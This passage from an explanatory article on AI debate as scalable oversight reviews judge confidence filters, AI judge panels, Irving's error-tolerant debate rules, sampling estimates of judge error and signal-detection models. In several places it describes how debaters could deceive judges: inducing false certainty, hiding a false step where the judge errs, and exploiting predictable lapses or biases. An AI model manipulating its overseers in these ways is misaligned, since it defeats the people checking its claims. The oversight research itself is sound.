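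The strictest of these filters kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60. The verdicts it rejected were right about 56% of the time, so a scheme using this filter would need another way to answer nearly three-quarters of its questions. One in four of the verdicts it kept was wrong, although the judges had said they were at least 85% sure. Confident verdicts were much more reliable in Khan and colleagues' trial, perhaps because the judges there read quotes that software had checked.

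How well a confidence filter works also depends on what has raised people's confidence. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73, a larger rise than after a debate, while accuracy fell slightly. Discussion also raised confidence without improving accuracy. If a developer chose a cut-off using judges who had not talked to each other and then added a discussion, more verdicts would pass the filter even though the judges were no more accurate. The safest course is to record confidence before any discussion and to retest the cut-off whenever the procedure changes.

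A filter that counts only confident verdicts toward training could also give AI debaters a reason to make judges feel certain, since a debater with a false answer would gain nothing from leaving the judge slightly persuaded. Carro and colleagues' debaters had not trained against these judges, so the 75% figure is no evidence of how well a filter would work with debaters that had.

### Panels of AI judges

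AI judges are cheaper than people, so a developer could use far more of them. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either the true or the false general belief. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the rest, so overall accuracy was bound to be close to 50%.

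Debate and voting did little to improve accuracy. In panels of three, the majority was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Where most of the copies had the false belief, the majority was right 12% of the time both before and after. Panels of seven were right 56.3% of the time, not reliably better than panels of three.

Letting the copies discuss the debate mainly produced conformity. In panels of three, copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% of the time for copies in the majority. When the researchers required a panel to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because they counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong.

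Minority judges who held the right answer also gave way more often than those who held the wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven). The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern would be troubling if it held generally, because debate relies on the truth being easier to defend. But the false beliefs came from instructions, and a model may keep an instructed belief when a person would give up a mistaken one. Among the people who talked in online rooms, nearly equal numbers switched in each direction.

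The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models and in which each judge had an invented background, such as a religion and a political affiliation. In these panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while 27.8% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in these panels, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of the same model. With three judges, the reversal was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped.

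Single AI judges that weren't instructed to hold particular beliefs started out far more accurate than people, probably because their training data included many of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Much of the small models' loss of accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first, and 42.4% when it came second. A hundred copies that all read the arguments in the same order would share this bias, and voting would not remove it. If half of the copies read each order, many of these errors would cancel out, with no need for more copies.

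## Building a scheme that tolerates wrong verdicts

Adding judges doesn't remove an error that most of them share, and a developer who doesn't know which questions produce such errors can't steer debates away from them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes designing the debate to tolerate these errors. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and looks for rules under which the right side wins no matter which questions those are.

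Irving starts from an imaginary, exhaustive debate in which people answer every leaf question that any line of argument could reach. A real debate is a shortcut to the same result. If people are systematically biased, even the exhaustive debate can give a wrong answer, however well the debaters play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge. Irving's rules are one way to do this.

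### Letting the challenger overwrite some verdicts

Alice defends a claim and Bob challenges it. Irving adds two rules:

- **Rewrite:** Bob chooses a set of questions. If the debate puts one of them to a judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
- **Infrequent:** Bob's set can make up at most a share ε of all questions, weighted by how often each one comes up.

If Irving's assumption is right, all the judges' errors fit into a set of this size. When Alice's claim is false, Bob can choose the questions the judges get wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then goes as if the judges had made no mistakes, and Alice loses. But Bob can also use his overwrites to attack a true claim, so Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

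Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally common, and judges are wrong on at most five of them (ε = 0.5%). Alice's claim is true if the answer to most of 15 particular questions is yes. Bob can overwrite five answers, so Alice needs at least 13 yes verdicts to keep a majority of eight and win. If her claim is false, she always loses, because at most seven of the answers are really yes and the judges' errors can add at most five more, for a total of 12. She can also lose when her claim is true, for example if she gets only ten yes verdicts.

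If Alice's claim instead requires all 15 answers to be yes, Bob needs to overwrite only one to make her lose, even if the claim is true and every verdict is right.

A claim can therefore lose under these rules without being false. In a comment on UK AISI's research plans, Irving described a protocol that would test whether changing some ε share of the answers could flip the result, and report uncertainty if so. In the majority example, the result would be yes with 13 or more yes verdicts, no with two or fewer, and uncertain otherwise. Irving acknowledged that this still requires a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

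### Which questions count toward ε

The value of ε depends on whether a developer measures it on the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily encounter) or the induced distribution (the questions trained debaters put to judges). Irving warns that judges could be wrong about nearly every question in a debate and still satisfy the assumption, if such questions are rare enough in ordinary life.

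Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on half of the questions in debates. If the developer lets Bob overwrite only 1% of the questions in debates, Bob can't correct most of the errors, and false claims can win. If the developer lets Bob overwrite any set that makes up 1% of ordinary questions, the scheme is safe because he can correct every error, but it is almost useless because he can probably also overwrite nearly everything an honest Alice relies on.

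A developer can avoid this mismatch by using the induced distribution for both the error rate and Bob's limit. But training under the new rules would probably change which questions the debaters ask, so the developer would have to measure the error rate again.

Another option is to measure errors among the questions that bear on a single claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to an ε share of the answers it uses are wrong. They use this property to check a single AI system without an opponent. To change the result of such a computation, the system would have to misreport more than an ε share of the human answers, and on the order of 1/ε random checks would probably expose that.

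Applying this measure to human error requires the stronger assumption that people are wrong on at most an ε share of the questions behind every claim. This assumption could easily fail for a claim about a subject that most people misunderstand. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing could help with errors that depend on wording, but neither method would correct a misconception that most people share.

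### A saved copy in place of an enormous list

Bob could not write down his set of questions in practice. There are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of just 100 letters. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other:

1. After the debate's main question is set, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. Cliff says whether he would reject any particular question. The developer restores him to his saved state after each answer.
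3. The developer draws questions at random from the chosen distribution and checks that Cliff doesn't reject more than an ε share of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff always starts from the same state, so he can't reject a question because Bob is losing, and Alice and Bob can anticipate what he will reject. The check in step 3 needs no human answers, so the developer can use a large sample. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject about 100 of 10,000 questions. If he rejected 2%, or about 200, the difference would be easy to detect.

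In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically what a checker gains by returning an AI system to an earlier state. The advantage disappears if the system can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't also restore. In a small experiment with a handwritten-digit recognition program as the judge, checking a computation took a median of about 76 of the judge's answers, even when the full computation used 67 million. The method works only for robust computations, and the experiment involved no people.

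Cliff has a harder job than the AI systems in that experiment, because before the debate begins he must be able to recognise the questions that judges would get wrong anywhere in the tree of arguments. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same questions, so Cliff can't receive a separate allowance for each branch. Irving's result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and he was less sure what would happen with realistic debaters.

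### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions judges would face have no known correct answer. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and a developer who knows the distribution can compare the judges with that team. Otherwise, a developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

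Irving said the second option, finding the largest error rate at which the scheme is still useful, "isn't amazing". Judges may be wrong more often than that. The safety case sketch leaves open the related question of how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

Dai also asked what kinds of questions have arguments that would survive. He imagined replacing the judges with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and having Alice make a claim about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could overwrite the oracle's answer to every relevant question.

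The worked example has the same problem on a larger scale. With 1,000 possible questions, Bob can overwrite five, but with a million he can overwrite 5,000, including all 15 that Alice needs. She is safe only if the questions she relies on make up enough of the distribution. Dai's argument assumes that Bob chooses his set after learning what the debate is about, as he seems to in the version with Cliff. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply did not address it.

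*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles fragile arguments differently, by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims. Suppose Alice says a claim is true because 66 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If most of the 99 don't really support it, at least 17 of her 66 are bad, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If she lists only 50, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

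If Alice's argument passes this test, Bob picks a subclaim, she divides it further, and a person judges the last one. As in prover-estimator debate, each extra round multiplies the number of debates needed. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on such arguments. Alice and Bob's protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to each question, not only on average.

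However, the proof assumes the final human verdict is correct, so it protects against fragile arguments but not mistaken judges. Irving, who has since cofounded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems.

Experiments can partly answer whether arguments about ordinary subjects are robust. UK AISI has asked for experiments with human participants in which researchers make small changes to an oversight protocol's inputs and measure how much the results change. It was not aware of any earlier work on this.

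### Estimating ε by sampling

Irving's first reply to Dai suggests a procedure. A developer runs the trained debaters and draws a random sample of the questions that reach the judges. A better-resourced team then answers the sampled questions without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the developer counts the disagreements.

If judges are wrong 1% of the time, the chance that 300 questions contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds no errors in about 300 questions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To make the same claim after finding one error, the developer would need a sample of 473 questions, or 628 after finding two. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error.

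Judges who meet the standard can still fail this test. If their true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. A developer who expects a rate close to the limit therefore needs a much larger sample. It would also be a mistake to keep drawing samples of 300 until one contained no errors.

The calculation assumes that the team's answers are correct. If the judges are perfect but the team is wrong on 1% of questions, a sample of 300 will contain about three disagreements. This makes the judges look worse than they are, though rechecking the disputed questions might correct it. Shared errors are more dangerous because they produce no disagreement. Suppose judges are wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and the team makes the same mistake on 25 of those. Only five of the errors show up as disagreements, so the estimated error rate is 0.5% when the true rate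 is 3%.

More time and expertise should remove errors caused by haste or missing knowledge. They are less likely to remove mistakes that specialists also make, and on some moral questions it may be unclear what a correct answer would be. Giving the team AI assistants could add shared errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that AI agents with the same weights, training methods and data tend to make related errors. If the assistants came from the same model as the debaters, they might miss the same flaws.

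Developers could first test the team on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but according to the safety case sketch, accuracy on those questions may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. UK AISI has a similar concern about experiments that compare a person and an AI model with a more expert person. Tasks that people can easily check may be unusually easy for an oversight method, and so hide the ways it fails.

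The sample must also come from the system the developer plans to use. If the developer trains the debaters further after the measurement, they may find questions that judges get wrong more often, and the old estimate would no longer apply.

An error rate below 1% would be far lower than any in the human trials of AI debate. In the most successful trial, judges were wrong 12% of the time, though they judged whole debates rather than single leaf questions. If the same rate applied to the questions behind a claim, Bob would need to be able to overwrite 12 of every 100 answers, and Alice would need at least 63 yes verdicts out of 100 to keep a majority after those overwrites.

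### How few human answers a debate can need

Tolerating errors usually means asking more questions, but much of debate's appeal is that it needs few. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate and the original input, to reach the right result.

In their main construction, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes

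log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do much better than log₂(*n*), where *n* is the number of input bits. That is about 20 for a million bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their theorem is weaker, because it shows only that the number grows in proportion to log *n* for any problem that debate can efficiently settle, and the multiple varies with the problem. If checking the original debate took *n*² steps, their formula would give about 43 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million.

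Most of these bits only tell the judge where to look, and the judge then checks a single step. This keeps the judge's work small, but the debate has no protection if the judge gets that step wrong. A dishonest Alice wins if she can put her false step where the judge will misjudge it. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters and questions about human values as open problems.

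*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that much of the earlier theory treats human judgments as correct by definition. Its own model allows the reviewer to make mistakes. The reviewer makes a series of checks, rejects the claim if any fails, and accepts it after enough have passed.

For example, a reviewer might check a long conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If 2% of the requirements conflict, it takes 149 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a conflict, even if the reviewer never overlooks one. But if the reviewer wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule will pass all 149 only 22% of the time. The model gives a guarantee about the whole review based on limits on each kind of mistake, but somebody still has to establish those limits for each task.

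### Modelling how judges go wrong

A single number like ε gives little information about what kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, treats a judge's ability to tell faulty claims from sound ones separately from the judge's general willingness to approve claims. It assumes that every claim seems suspicious to the judge to some degree, that faulty claims tend to seem more suspicious, and that the judge flags any claim whose suspiciousness is above a personal cut-off.

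The judge's ability to tell the claims apart, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), is

*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty claims flagged) − *z*(share of sound claims flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A judge who can't tell the difference has a *d*′ of zero.

Suppose a judge flags 60% of faulty steps and 15% of sound ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.29. A developer who is losing too many true arguments might ask the judge to be more lenient, so that the judge flags only 2% of sound steps. If only the cut-off moves, the judge will catch 22% of faulty steps. To keep catching 60%, the judge would need a *d*′ of 2.31, which would take better evidence or more skill.

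In the trial about COVID-19 claims, the same calculation measures how well judges told right advice from wrong when a consultant opposed their first answer. Sceptical judges had a *d*′ of 0.86 and mainstream judges 0.49. This suggests that sceptical judges were better at recognising wrong advice, not just more stubborn, but the difference could be due to chance.

One proposal would apply this method to every subclaim in a debate. Judges would rate each subclaim and give their confidence, and a related statistic, *meta-d*′, would measure how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Another AI model, trained on the results of psychology experiments, would flag subclaims that seem likely to exploit a bias, and the scheme would block them or show the judge a warning. Bob could use such flags to decide which questions to overwrite. It is unclear whether a model trained on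 short laboratory tasks could recognise manipulation in a long argument.

A high average *d*′ can also hide a type of question on which the judge has no ability. Researchers can calculate *d*′ separately for each type, but only for the types they think to test.

Roger Dearnaley, replying to Irving, argued that oversight needs a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and how many they make depends on the person and the task. Dearnaley expected some of these conditions to produce mostly random errors, and manipulation to produce errors in a predictable direction. A commenter on UK AISI's plans doubted the distinction between random and systematic error, asking what error isn't systematic given a detailed enough model of the person. An AI system that knows how long the judge has been working could predict a lapse that looks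 random to a researcher.
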